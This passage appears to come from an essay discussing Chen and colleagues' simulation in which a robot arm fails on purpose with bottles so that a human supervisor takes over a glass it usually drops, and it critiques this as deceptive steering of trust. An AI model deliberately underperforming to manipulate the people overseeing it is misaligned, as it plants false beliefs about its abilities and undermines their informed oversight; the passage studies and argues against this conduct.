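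Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it move the glass would lose the team 7.8 points on average, so the person should take over. The robot could also fail on purpose. It first reached for the can to gauge how much the person trusted it. If the person did not intervene, it failed with the bottles so that the person would be worried enough to take over the glass. This plan scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximize trust.

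The result supports the idea that maximum trust is the wrong goal, but no real person took part in the deliberate failures. The simulation compared these failures only with an undesirable plan. It did not include a robot that warns people about the glass, because the arm could not speak. When deliberate failure was not an option, the program had the robot start with the glass, at a point when people were still inclined to step in.

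Deliberate failures also give people a false belief about what the robot can do. The robot can move bottles, but after watching it drop them, a person may start moving them instead. In the example with easy and hard jobs, the robot would be failing on easy jobs so that the supervisor takes over hard ones. The person may make the right decision about the glass for the wrong reason, and will be no better prepared to decide about a china cup. The program cannot represent this problem because it treats trust as a single number for everything the robot does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with separate kinds of trust might be more accurate.

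One way to tell informing from steering is to ask whether the effect would survive if people knew how it was produced. If a caption explains that a designer chose ten clips because they show a robot stuck on wet grass, the clips are still good evidence that wet grass is a problem. But a robot that drops a bottle on purpose gives people reason to worry about its grip only if they mistake the drop for a real failure. People who found out about the trick might also wonder whether later, genuine failures were staged.

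A robot can influence how much people rely on it without faking anything. When an arm that never dropped anything moved three bottles before the glass, people got a fair impression of it. If the arm that drops nine glasses in ten followed the same sequence, its successes with the bottles would be real, but they would encourage people not to intervene when it reached for the glass. To inform people, its designer would have to show it attempting a glass or tell them how often it breaks one.
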